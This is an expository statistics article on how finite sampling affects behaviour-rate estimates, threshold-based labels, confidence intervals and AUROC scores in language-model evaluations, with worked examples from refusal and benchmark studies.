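# Finite-sample uncertainty in AUROC and threshold-based labels of model behaviour

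## From repeated samples to a label and a ranking score

Finite-sample uncertainty is the error that comes from measuring something only a limited number of times. It is a problem in testing large language models because a model can answer the same prompt differently on every run. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model complies with a harmful request therefore runs the prompt several times, counts the runs in which the model complied, and labels the behaviour present if the share passes some threshold. These yes-or-no labels are then treated as the correct answers when grading methods that predict or detect the behaviour. The usual grade is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well a method's scores rank the yes cases above the no cases.

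Sampling noise affects both the labels and the AUROC. A prompt that is run only a few times can land on the wrong side of the threshold and get the wrong label. Even if every label is right, the AUROC is still uncertain because it is computed from a limited set of prompts.

Forecasters of model behaviour depend on such labels. In *Alignment Forecasting*, for instance, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) used labels based on 20 samples per question to score predictions of whether extra training would make a model misbehave. Developers of detectors for hallucination (fluent but false output) and other misbehaviour also use such labels, as do evaluators who declare that a model has crossed a safety threshold.

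### Why a behaviour is a rate

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model samples one, meaning that it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable.

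Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different completions to the same prompt. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines blog post, Horace He gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The completions differed because a server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, which affects the rounding. With software whose arithmetic does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical, though in a separate speed test the improved version of that software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical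 Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics chips also matter, and that a small rounding difference early on can lead a reasoning model to a different chain of thought.

Some models do not let users change the temperature. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, a software vendor's compatibility page, lists temperature among the parameters that Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 do not support. According to an error message that a user posted in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, GPT-5 nano accepts only the value 1. Even when a model does give a repeatable answer, that one answer is weak evidence of how often users will see the behaviour if they run the model at temperature 1.

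*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this variation in refusals by giving 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small models (7 to 12 billion parameters) and collecting 20 responses per prompt from each, five at each of four temperatures. Another language model judged whether each response was a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts drew more than one kind of response. At temperature 0 the figure was still 5 to 12 percent, though some of that came from inconsistency in the judge. One request for a copyrighted passage got 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones. Such variation also occurs outside safety tests. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that 10 to 34 percent of output variance arises within a single model, and warns against judging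 a prompt by one sample.

The question "does the model comply with this prompt?" may have no yes-or-no answer, but the prompt has a probability of compliance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that one sampled output for a given query shows the behaviour. They found many queries for which this probability is below 0.01 but not zero, so a small test would record them as safe. We call this probability the true rate, $p$.

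The true rate $p$ depends on the temperature and the judge as well as the prompt. When Larsen had two judge models classify the responses of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with mixed behaviour was 32 percent under one judge and 27.3 percent under the other. More samples will not remove that difference, because the judges are in effect measuring slightly different behaviours.

### From the count to the label

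An item is whatever receives one label. It may be a prompt, or a combination of a model, a training dataset and a type of failure. For each item the evaluator draws $n$ samples, and a judge marks each one as showing the behaviour or not. The number that show it is the count $k$, and $k/n$ is the measured rate, an estimate of $p$. The evaluator then compares the measured rate with a threshold $t$:

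$$y = 1 \text{ if } k/n > t, \qquad y = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

An item with $y=1$ is a positive, an item with $y=0$ is a negative, and the prevalence is the share of items that are positive. The evaluator wants the label that $p$ itself would give, which is 1 if $p > t$. If that label differs from $y$, the item has a label flip. Flips can't be seen directly because $p$ is unobserved.

For the copyrighted passage, let the behaviour be full compliance. Then $k=3$, $n=20$ and the measured rate is 0.15. The 20 responses span four temperatures, so this rate estimates an average over those settings, not the rate at any one of them. The item is positive if $t=0.1$ and negative if $t=0.5$. The evaluator chooses the threshold and can have a decent reason to set it high. Jones and colleagues, for example, use a threshold on the elicitation probability to identify queries that produce a behaviour routinely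 rather than rarely.

A forecaster or detector gives each item a score, normally without seeing the $n$ samples. The score can be a probability or any other number, as long as a higher score means "more likely positive". The AUROC compares the scores with the labels.

Larsen's study labels a prompt "unstable" if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses fall in the most common category (a share below 0.8). For Llama 3.1 8B, 14.3 percent of the prompts were unstable. A simple statistical classifier predicted the label from surface features such as word count and average word length with an AUROC of 0.73 (95 percent confidence interval 0.69 to 0.78). A single response can decide the label when 15 or 16 responses fall in the most common category. A new set of 20 responses per prompt would therefore change some labels, and the AUROC would change as a result.

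### AUROC by counting pairs

The AUROC is the probability that a random positive item has a higher score than a random negative one, where a tie counts half. With $P$ positives and $N$ negatives there are $P \times N$ pairs to check:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{(\text{pairs in which the positive scores higher}) + \tfrac12(\text{tied pairs})}{P \times N}$$

Suppose that three positives have the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three negatives have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs.

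| | negative 0.6 | negative 0.3 | negative 0.2 | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| positive 0.6 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |
| positive 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The points add up to 7.5, and 7.5/9 = 0.833.

The 7.5 is the Mann–Whitney $U$ statistic, used to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. Ranking is quicker than counting pairs for larger sets. Ranks start at 1 for the lowest score, and tied scores each get the average of the ranks they occupy, so 0.2 gets rank 1, 0.3 gets 2, 0.4 gets 3, the two 0.6s get 4.5 each and 0.9 gets 6. The positives' ranks sum to 13.5. Subtracting $P(P+1)/2 = 6$, the smallest sum that three items could have, gives 7.5. Some textbooks and programs report the smaller of $U$ and $PN-U$, which here would be 1.5. Dividing that by 9 would wrongly give 0.167, the AUROC of the same scores with their order reversed.

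AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve is based on flagging every item that scores at or above a cut-off (not to be confused with $t$, which applies to measured rates). The true positive rate is the share of positives flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives flagged. As the cut-off falls, these rates trace the curve, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. In the example, the curve starts at (0, 0) and rises to (0, 1/3) at a cut-off of 0.9. At 0.6, a positive and a negative are flagged together, so the curve runs diagonally to (1/3, 2/3). It reaches (1/3, 1) at 0.4, then runs along the top to (1, 1). The area under the diagonal stretch is 1/6 and the area under the top stretch is 2/3, for a total of 5/6, or 0.833 again.

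A forecaster who ranks every positive above every negative gets an AUROC of 1, and random scores get 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all six leaves it unchanged, even though the halved scores would be quite different as probabilities. AUROC is also relative to a set of labels. The formula treats the labels $y$ as known, so it does not account for uncertainty in them.

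### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

If an evaluator repeated the entire study many times with fresh data, the estimate would vary between repetitions. The standard error is the standard deviation of those estimates, or roughly how far a typical one falls from their average. Evaluators usually run only one study, so they use a formula to estimate the standard error. For an average over $N$ independent items, the formula is the standard deviation of the individual results divided by $\sqrt{N}$. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/164}$, or about 4 percentage points. Halving that error would take four times as many problems.

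A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that should capture the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95 percent. The most common method is to take the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 42 to 58 percent for the HumanEval model. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval actually contains the true value. A "95 percent" interval with 85 percent coverage is too narrow, and readers cannot detect this from a single study's output. The plus-or-minus method tends to produce intervals that are too narrow when samples are few and the rate is near 0 or 1, so statisticians have developed other interval formulas for rates.

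All three ideas depend on what a "repetition" redraws. It might be new samples on the same prompts, or it might be new prompts as well. Wang calls the variation from repeated answers to one question prediction noise, and the variation from which questions happened to be in the test data noise. If an evaluation has $N$ items with $n$ samples each, the squared standard error of the average measured rate is

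$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{N} + \frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{N\,n}.$$

The first term is the data noise and the second is the prediction noise. Suppose that half of all possible prompts have a true rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1, and that the evaluator draws 100 of them at random. Then $\text{Var}(p)$ is 0.16 and the average of $p(1-p)$ is 0.09. The standard error is 0.050 with one sample per prompt, 0.041 with 20, and 0.040 with infinitely many, so only more prompts can reduce it below 0.040. Data noise is the larger term in this example, but prediction noise was typically larger when Wang compared pairs of models question by question, because the same questions are hard for similar models and much of the data noise cancels.

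Rerunning the same prompts and reporting the spread measures only prediction noise. This is enough for a claim about those prompts, but not for one about prompts the model will receive later. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds prompt wording as another random component, which averages out over several wordings. The choice of temperature or scoring method does not average out within one design, so the paper's advice is to report how much the result changes with that choice.

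Having few items and having few samples per item both cause error in the AUROC. With few items, the AUROC can change depending on which items are drawn. In the example with nine pairs, suppose the draw had included a positive with a score of 0.7 instead of the one with 0.4. The AUROC would be 8.5/9 = 0.944, although the forecaster is no better. With few samples per item, an item can get the wrong label, and adding more items does not correct it. Suppose the original six items are kept, but the true rate of the item with a score of 0.4 is below the threshold, so its positive label was a flip. With the right label, there are two positives and four negatives, and the AUROC is 7.5/8 = 0.938.

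### A running example

The effect of sampling noise is easier to calculate when the true rates are known, which is only possible in an invented example. In this one, 200 prompts have true rates from 0.0025 to 0.9975, in steps of 0.005. An evaluator draws $n=21$ samples from each prompt, 4,200 in all, and sets the threshold at $t=0.5$. Because 21 is odd, no measured rate can equal 0.5, and a prompt gets a positive label when 11 or more of its samples show the behaviour. Labels based on the true rates would be positive for 100 prompts and negative for the other 100.

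The example assumes an even spread, which makes labelling harder because it puts 20 of the 200 prompts within 0.05 of the threshold. Real sets can be very different. In Larsen's data for Llama 3.1 8B, 68 percent of the prompts got the same classification in all 20 responses, so most of them probably have rates near 0 or 1. In other respects the example makes labelling easier, since its samples are independent, all come from one temperature setting, and are judged without error.

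## How precisely a few samples measure a behaviour rate

If an evaluator ran the same prompt another $n$ times, the measured rate $k/n$ would usually come out a little different. The size of that variation is easy to work out if the samples are independent and the true rate $p$ stays the same throughout. The count $k$ then follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

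To get the standard error, score each sample as 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The average score is $p$. A score of 1 lies $1-p$ above that average and occurs with probability $p$, while a score of 0 lies $p$ below it and occurs with probability $1-p$. The variance of one score is therefore $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. Variances of independent samples add up, so $k$ has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing $k$ by $n$ divides the variance by $n^2$, which gives

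$$\text{SE}(k/n) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

In the running example, with $n=21$, a prompt with a true rate of 0.55 has a standard error of 0.109. Its rate is less than half a standard error above the threshold of 0.5, so its label is quite likely to flip. The standard error shrinks as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, but as $p$ approaches 0 it grows relative to the rate. With 20 samples and a true rate of 0.02, the standard error is 0.031, which is larger than the rate.

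### Four intervals for one rate

The formula contains $p$, which the evaluator does not know. Common confidence intervals differ in how they handle this.

The Wald interval replaces $p$ with the measured rate $\hat p = k/n$ and applies the plus-or-minus method, with $z=1.96$ for 95 percent:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

The Wilson interval keeps the unknown $p$ in the standard error. It contains every $p$ for which the measured rate is no more than $z$ standard errors away, with the standard error calculated from that same $p$. The condition $(\hat p - p)^2 \le z^2 p(1-p)/n$ is a quadratic inequality in $p$, and its end points are

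$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \pm z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n+z^2}.$$

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the $p$ at which a count of $k$ or more has a probability of 2.5 percent, and its upper end is the $p$ at which a count of $k$ or fewer has a probability of 2.5 percent. The lower end is 0 if $k=0$, and the upper end is 1 if $k=n$. This guarantees coverage of at least 95 percent.

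The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value of $p$ is before any data are collected, and updates it with the count. The prior is Beta(½, ½), which puts extra weight near 0 and 1. The updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta($k+½$, $n-k+½$), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile.

The middle column below is for the request for a copyrighted passage, which got 3 full answers in 20 responses, and it treats all 20 as samples from a single setting. The last column is for a prompt that never produces the behaviour.

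| 95 percent interval | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.006 to 0.306 | 0 to 0 |
| Wilson | 0.052 to 0.360 | 0 to 0.161 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.032 to 0.379 | 0 to 0.168 |
| Jeffreys | 0.044 to 0.349 | 0 to 0.117 |

All four intervals for 3 of 20 are at least about 0.3 wide. Twenty samples can show that the model doesn't usually comply fully with this prompt, but they can't distinguish a rate of 0.06 from one of 0.34.

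A posterior also gives the probability that $p$ exceeds a threshold $t$. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each prompt its own Beta posterior and combines these probabilities into a distribution for the number of prompts above the threshold. With only 20 samples, the choice of prior still matters. If 3 of the 20 show the behaviour and $t=0.1$, the probability is 79 percent under the Jeffreys prior and 85 percent under a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible.

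### Why the Wald interval fails near 0 and 1

The Wald interval for 0 of 20 has zero width, even though a prompt with a true rate of 0.1 will produce 0 of 20 about 12 percent of the time. Other low counts have a milder form of the same problem, because when $k$ is low by chance, the centre of the interval is too low and the estimated standard error is too small. Suppose that $p=0.15$ and $n=20$. A count of 1 gives an interval that ends at 0.146 and so misses the true rate. Counts of 0 and 1 together have a probability of 17.6 percent, while the counts that miss on the other side (8 or more) have a probability of 0.6 percent.

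The consequences are worst for rare behaviours. At a true rate of 0.01, 20 samples contain no occurrence 82 percent of the time. The nominal 95 percent Wald interval then contains the true rate in only 18 percent of repeated samples, compared with 98 percent for the Wilson interval.

Coverage also jumps as $p$ changes. The $n+1$ possible counts give only $n+1$ possible intervals, and the coverage at a given $p$ is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain it. When $p$ moves past the end of one interval, coverage loses that count's whole probability at once. At $n=20$, Wald coverage falls from 95.2 percent at $p=0.145$ to 81.9 percent at $p=0.15$, because the interval for a count of 1 ends between them. Wilson coverage rises from 94.1 to 97.8 percent between the same two values, but stays much closer to 95.

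Changing $n$ also moves the end points, so a larger sample can have worse coverage. At $p=0.5$, where the Wald interval should be at its best, its coverage is 95.1 percent with 17 samples and 91.9 percent with 40. Textbook rules about when the interval is safe therefore work poorly. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call these rules misleading and find that erratic coverage is far more widespread than statisticians had appreciated. They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small $n$ and the Agresti–Coull interval, a simpler relative of Wilson's, for larger $n$.

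### How small is too small for the usual error bars?

People who evaluate language models have had much the same argument about error bars on benchmark scores. Their sample is usually a set of different questions with one answer each, but the arithmetic for a yes-or-no result is the same.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. For yes-or-no results, this gives the Wald interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using this method with fewer than a few hundred data points. They tested it by simulation, so that they knew the true accuracy and could count how often each type of interval contained it (the interval's coverage). They drew 100 true accuracies evenly at random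 between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for 80,000 datasets in all.

With 100 questions, the 95 percent interval from the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time. It did worse on smaller sets, partly because more of them had answers that were all right or all wrong, which gives an interval of zero width. The design spread true accuracies evenly, so every number of correct answers from 0 to $N$ was equally likely, and the expected share of such datasets was $2/(N+1)$. That is half of the datasets with 3 questions, 18 percent with 10, and 2 percent with 100.

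The bootstrap did not help, because it estimates uncertainty by recomputing the accuracy on data resampled from the original answers, and resampling a dataset with no successes can only produce more datasets with no successes. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to the stated coverage. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either, and consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide in practice. For 3 of 20, the uniform prior gives an interval of 0.054 to 0.363, almost the same as Wilson. The Bayesian intervals were too wide when the simulated accuracies were bunched together instead of evenly spread, but this problem shrank quickly with more data.

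The disagreement with Miller is narrower than the titles suggest, and concerns benchmarks of around 100 to 300 questions. Miller assumes a large number of questions, and calculates that a new benchmark needs about 1,000 to detect a 3-point difference between models. Both papers accept the central limit theorem at that size. HumanEval, with 164 problems, falls in the disputed range, and Miller uses the usual standard errors for it. Wang takes a middle position. At 100 questions, he considers the approximation errors significant only for very high confidence levels.

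How much the choice matters at that size depends on the rate. For 137 successes in 164, the Wald interval is 0.779 to 0.892 and the Wilson interval is 0.771 to 0.884, a difference that would rarely change a decision. For 2 in 164, the upper ends are 0.029 and 0.043, which matters a lot if the 2 are dangerous responses. Wilson is just as easy to compute, so there is little reason to use Wald even where it is adequate. At 20 samples per prompt, the argument for relying on the central limit theorem does not apply.

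### Noise from the prompts and noise from the runs

An interval for one prompt's rate covers only the prediction noise from repeated runs, which is the noise that matters for that prompt's label. An average over prompts also has data noise from the choice of prompts.

Miller compares the variance from the true rates with the variance from the runs when the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the running example. The variance of the true rates is 1/12 and the average of $p(1-p)$ is 1/6, so with one sample per prompt, two thirds of the total variance comes from the runs. Compared with one sample, two samples per prompt cut the total variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths, and no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds.

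If the 200 prompts in the running example were drawn at random from such a spread, the standard error of their average measured rate would be 0.035 with one sample per prompt and 0.021 with 21. More samples per prompt could not reduce it below 0.020. Treating all 4,200 responses as independent would give a standard error of 0.008, which is far too small because responses to the same prompt share its true rate.

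Prompts can also be related to each other, as when several questions refer to the same text. Miller accounts for the correlation within each such group with a clustered standard error. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the simple one. But in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors had poor coverage on small sets, and only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage at every size.

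Wang measured both kinds of noise on real benchmarks, mostly for the difference between two models on the same questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with about 1,000 answers per model and question, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise. The ratio was about a sixth for two training runs from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks.

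These ratios do not apply to the average rate of a single model, because much of the data noise cancels in a comparison. They also come only from tests of correctness, and refusals may behave differently. Most prompts in Larsen's data got the same classification in all 20 responses, so they would contribute very little prediction noise.

Lowering the temperature can reduce the variation between repeated runs (prediction noise) while increasing the variation between questions (data noise). In a hypothetical true-or-false test by Miller, the model's rates on the questions are evenly spread between 0 and 1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0, each rate becomes 0 or 1, which triples the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed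 about the same.

Taking few samples per prompt also makes the true rates look more spread out than they are. The variance of the measured rates is the variance of the true rates plus the average of $p(1-p)/n$. If the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, measured rates based on 5 samples have a variance 40 percent too large, and adding more prompts does not correct this. Wang estimates the excess as the average of $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$ and subtracts it. Without this correction, his estimates of the data variance between two models on MATH500, using 5 answers per question, had a relative error of 70 percent even with 2,000 resampled questions.

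Another solution is to fit a single curve to the true rates of all items. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) does this with one Beta distribution or a mixture of several. This helps most with quantities that magnify small errors, such as the chance that 60 attempts at a task all succeed. A task with a true success rate of 0.95 succeeds in all of 10 trials 60 percent of the time. Its measured rate is then 1, which implies that 60 successes in a row are certain, but their actual probability is about 5 percent. With 10 trials per task, the average error for this quantity was 12 percentage points using measured rates directly and 5 using the fitted curve. Direct estimates were better once the number of trials reached the number of attempts in question. Fitting a curve does not remove the uncertainty of a small test. With 30 tasks and 5 trials each, the 95 percent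 intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide.

### When runs vary more than the binomial model predicts

The binomial formula understates the uncertainty if something shifts the rate for a whole batch of runs. For example, a web-searching agent's runs may all happen on a day when an important site is down, or the provider may change the software behind a model between batches. Runs in the same batch then resemble each other more than independent runs would, and results vary more between batches than the binomial model predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion.

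The usual model for it is the Beta-Binomial. For each batch, the rate is drawn from a Beta distribution with mean $\mu$ and concentration $\kappa$, and the count is then binomial with that rate. A larger $\kappa$ keeps the rates closer to $\mu$. The correlation between two runs in the same batch is $\rho = 1/(\kappa+1)$, and the variance of the measured rate is

$$\text{Var}(k/n) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

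With $\mu=0.15$, $n=20$ and a modest correlation of 0.05 (so $\kappa=19$), the factor in brackets is 1.95, and the standard error rises from 0.080 to 0.111. The 20 runs give about as much information as 10 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of runs in the same batch would give no more information than $1/\rho = 20$ independent runs, so an evaluator who wants more precision needs more batches.

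Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (2026), fitted this kind of model to AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. They began with a Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. Replacing the binomial with a Beta-Binomial markedly improved the fit on both benchmarks. The ranking of agents hardly changed (rank correlation at least 0.995), but the standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. The Beta-Binomial also fit better in *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities. It beat the binomial by 155 points, with a standard error of 21, on a measure of how well a model predicts data left out of the fit.

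Such results could arise because runs in a batch depend on each other, or because some agents are unusually good or bad at particular tasks, which a model with only ability and difficulty cannot represent. A Beta-Binomial would account for that mismatch even if every run were independent, in which case the binomial formula would still give the right error bars for each agent and task, whereas dependence between runs would make them wrong. With one batch per task, evaluators cannot tell the two explanations apart, because a rate that shifted only for that batch looks the same as one that always differs from the model's prediction. They can find out by repeating some prompts on different days and checking whether the measured rates differ by more than the binomial standard error would explain.

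### Randomness in the judge

A language model used as a judge may give different verdicts on the same response. As Kher and colleagues point out, this leaves the binomial calculation intact if each response gets one verdict, but $p$ then describes the model and the judge together. Let $r$ be the share of responses that really show the behaviour, $s$ the probability that the judge flags such a response, and $f$ the probability that it flags a harmless one. Then

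$$p = s\,r + f\,(1-r).$$

With $r=0.02$, $s=0.9$ and $f=0.05$, the evaluator measures a rate of 0.067 on average, more than three times the rate of actual misbehaviour. Taking more samples narrows the interval around 0.067, and with enough of them the interval will exclude the actual rate of 0.02.

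## Why items near the threshold get the wrong label

If a model complies with a prompt 90 percent of the time and the threshold is 50 percent, 20 samples almost always give the right label, because the chance of seeing 10 or fewer compliant responses is below 1 in 100,000. If the model complies 55 percent of the time, 20 samples give the wrong label about two times in five.

### The chance that one label flips

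Let $K$ be the smallest count that earns a positive label, which is the first whole number above $nt$. An item with $p>t$ flips if its count falls short of $K$, and an item with $p \le t$ flips if its count reaches $K$:

$$P(\text{flip}) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k} \;\text{ if } p>t, \qquad P(\text{flip}) = \sum_{k=K}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k} \;\text{ if } p\le t.$$

The normal approximation is easier to interpret:

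$$P(\text{flip}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|p-t|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The fraction is the distance from the threshold in standard errors. An item one standard error away flips about 16 percent of the time, and an item two standard errors away about 2 percent.

The table compares the two formulas for $n=20$ and $t=0.5$, so that a positive label needs at least 11 occurrences.

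| true rate | exact flip probability | normal approximation | approximation with 0.525 in place of $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.40 | 13% | 18% | 13% |
| 0.45 | 25% | 33% | 25% |
| 0.55 | 41% | 33% | 41% |
| 0.60 | 24% | 18% | 25% |
| 0.70 | 5% | 3% | 4% |

The exact values are lopsided because of ties. A count of 10 out of 20 is a rate of exactly 0.5, which the rule $k/n>t$ labels negative. The cutoff is therefore halfway between 10 and 11, at 10.5/20 = 0.525, and using that value in the approximation removes most of the error.

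### What the tie rule does

An item with a true rate of 0.5 has an 18 percent chance of a count of exactly 10, which is a tie. It gets a positive label 41 percent of the time if ties count as negative and 59 percent if they count as positive.

With 20 samples instead of 21, nearly 10 of the 200 prompts in the running example would tie. Counting ties as negatives would give a prevalence of about 48 percent, and about 11 prompts would wrongly lose a positive label while 6 would wrongly gain one. Counting ties as positives would give a prevalence of about 52 percent and swap those two error counts, so the total number of flips would stay the same.

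An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing $n$ so that $nt$ is a whole number plus one half, which puts the dividing line exactly at $t$. For $t=0.5$, any odd $n$ works. For $t=0.1$, $n$ can be 5, 15, 25 and so on. Avoiding ties is not enough, because the dividing line can still be away from $t$. With $t=0.1$ and $n=21$, no tie is possible, but a positive label needs 3 occurrences, so the dividing line is at $2.5/21 \approx 0.119$.

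In the extreme case, each item is sampled once and labelled positive if that sample shows the behaviour. Whatever the threshold, an item is then more likely than not to be labelled positive if its true rate is above 0.5. An evaluator who wants to know which tasks a system performs reliably cannot tell from one success whether the success rate is 0.6 or 0.99. Kher and colleagues compared single runs with repeated runs on four benchmarks. On GAIA, a test of web-searching assistants, the system passed 17 of 27 questions in a single run, but the most likely number of questions with a success rate above 0.9 was 6.

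### How many labels flip in a whole set

Researchers in educational testing have long worked on the same problem. In a pass-or-fail exam, the student corresponds to the item and each question to a sample. Mellenbergh, Koppelaar and van der Linden used the binomial model to calculate what shares of a statistics class wrongly passed or wrongly failed. Rudner (2001), in *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees*, points out that any test that isn't perfectly reliable must misclassify some people. In a later article, Rudner gives the example of a 10-question test that classified 81 percent of examinees correctly.

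The expected share of errors depends on the probability of misclassification at each level of ability and the number of examinees at each level (Magnano, Tannoia and Andrà, 2015, *A Priori Reliability of Tests with Cut Score*). For model behaviour, these are the flip probability at each true rate and the density $f(p)$ of true rates. The density at the threshold, $f(t)$, is the share of items per unit of rate near $t$. If 10 percent of items have true rates within 0.05 of the threshold, a band 0.1 wide, then $f(t)$ is about $0.1/0.1 = 1$.

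The expected share of flipped labels is the integral of $P(\text{flip})\,f(p)$ over all $p$. Only items within a few standard errors of $t$ contribute much, so $f(t)$ can stand in for $f(p)$, and $s=\sqrt{t(1-t)/n}$ can stand in for the standard error. Writing $x$ for the distance from the threshold in standard errors, and counting both sides, gives

$$\text{flipped share} \approx 2 f(t)\,s\int_0^\infty \Phi(-x)\,dx.$$

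The integral equals $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40, so

$$\text{flipped share} \approx 0.80\, f(t)\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{n}}.$$

In the running example, $f(0.5)=1$ and $n=21$, so the formula gives 8.7 percent. The exact figure is 8.4 percent, or about 17 of the 200 prompts. The formula's result is slightly high because it treats the standard error as constant, when it actually shrinks as $p$ moves away from 0.5.

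Because of the square root, quadrupling the number of samples only halves the number of flips. Giles and Haji-Ali (2018), in *Multilevel nested simulation for efficient risk estimation*, prove a general version of this for finance, where the items are market scenarios and the goal is to estimate how many cause a large loss. They show that the share of wrong labels shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, provided the density of scenarios near the threshold is bounded. Their bound is about five times as large as the formula above because they don't assume a particular shape for the distribution of sampling errors.

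The formula fails when the threshold is within a standard error or two of 0 or 1. If true rates are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.01 and each item has 20 samples, the formula gives 1.8 percent of items the wrong label, but the true figure is 3.9 percent. Nearly all of these mislabelled items have true rates above the threshold but no occurrences of the behaviour in their samples.

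It also fails when many items have the same true rate, since $f(t)$ then has no useful value. If every prompt had a true rate of 0.55, labels based on 20 samples each would be wrong for 41 percent of them. If runs depend on each other, $n$ should be the equivalent number of independent runs. When 20 runs are equivalent to only 10 independent ones, the share of flipped labels is about 1.4 times as large.

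When few items have true rates in the middle of the range, as is probably the case in Larsen's refusal data, far fewer items get the wrong label than in the running example. If the density of true rates at the threshold were $f(0.5)=0.3$, labels based on 21 samples per item would be wrong for only 2.6 percent of items.

Label flips are concentrated near the threshold. Many statistical corrections for wrong labels assume that all positives are equally likely to be mislabelled, and likewise all negatives. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) treat noise that peaks at the boundary between classes as a separate model. They consider it a reasonable description of human annotators, who make more mistakes on harder cases. The model also describes threshold labels well, and flips near the threshold affect an AUROC differently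 from flips that are equally likely throughout a class.

### When flips change the prevalence

In the running example, about 8 prompts wrongly get a positive label and about 8 wrongly get a negative one, so the expected prevalence stays at 50 percent. An evaluator who doubled the number of samples and saw the same prevalence might conclude that the labels were right, although many would still be wrong.

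The flips do not cancel if more items lie just below the threshold than just above it. More items are then in a position to cross upwards by chance, and the prevalence comes out too high. A second effect works through the noise itself. If $t$ is below 0.5, items just above it have larger standard errors than items just below it, which sends slightly more of them the wrong way and lowers the prevalence. For large $n$, the two effects together give

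$$\text{prevalence bias} \approx -\frac{1}{2n}\,\frac{d}{dt}\bigl[f(t)\,t(1-t)\bigr].$$

*Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the corresponding limit on the size of the bias, taken from earlier work by Gordy and Juneja. This bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, faster than the flips do. The theorem assumes smoothly distributed errors, but counts are whole numbers. For counts, the formula works only if the dividing line is at $t$. Otherwise, the shift in the line adds its own bias.

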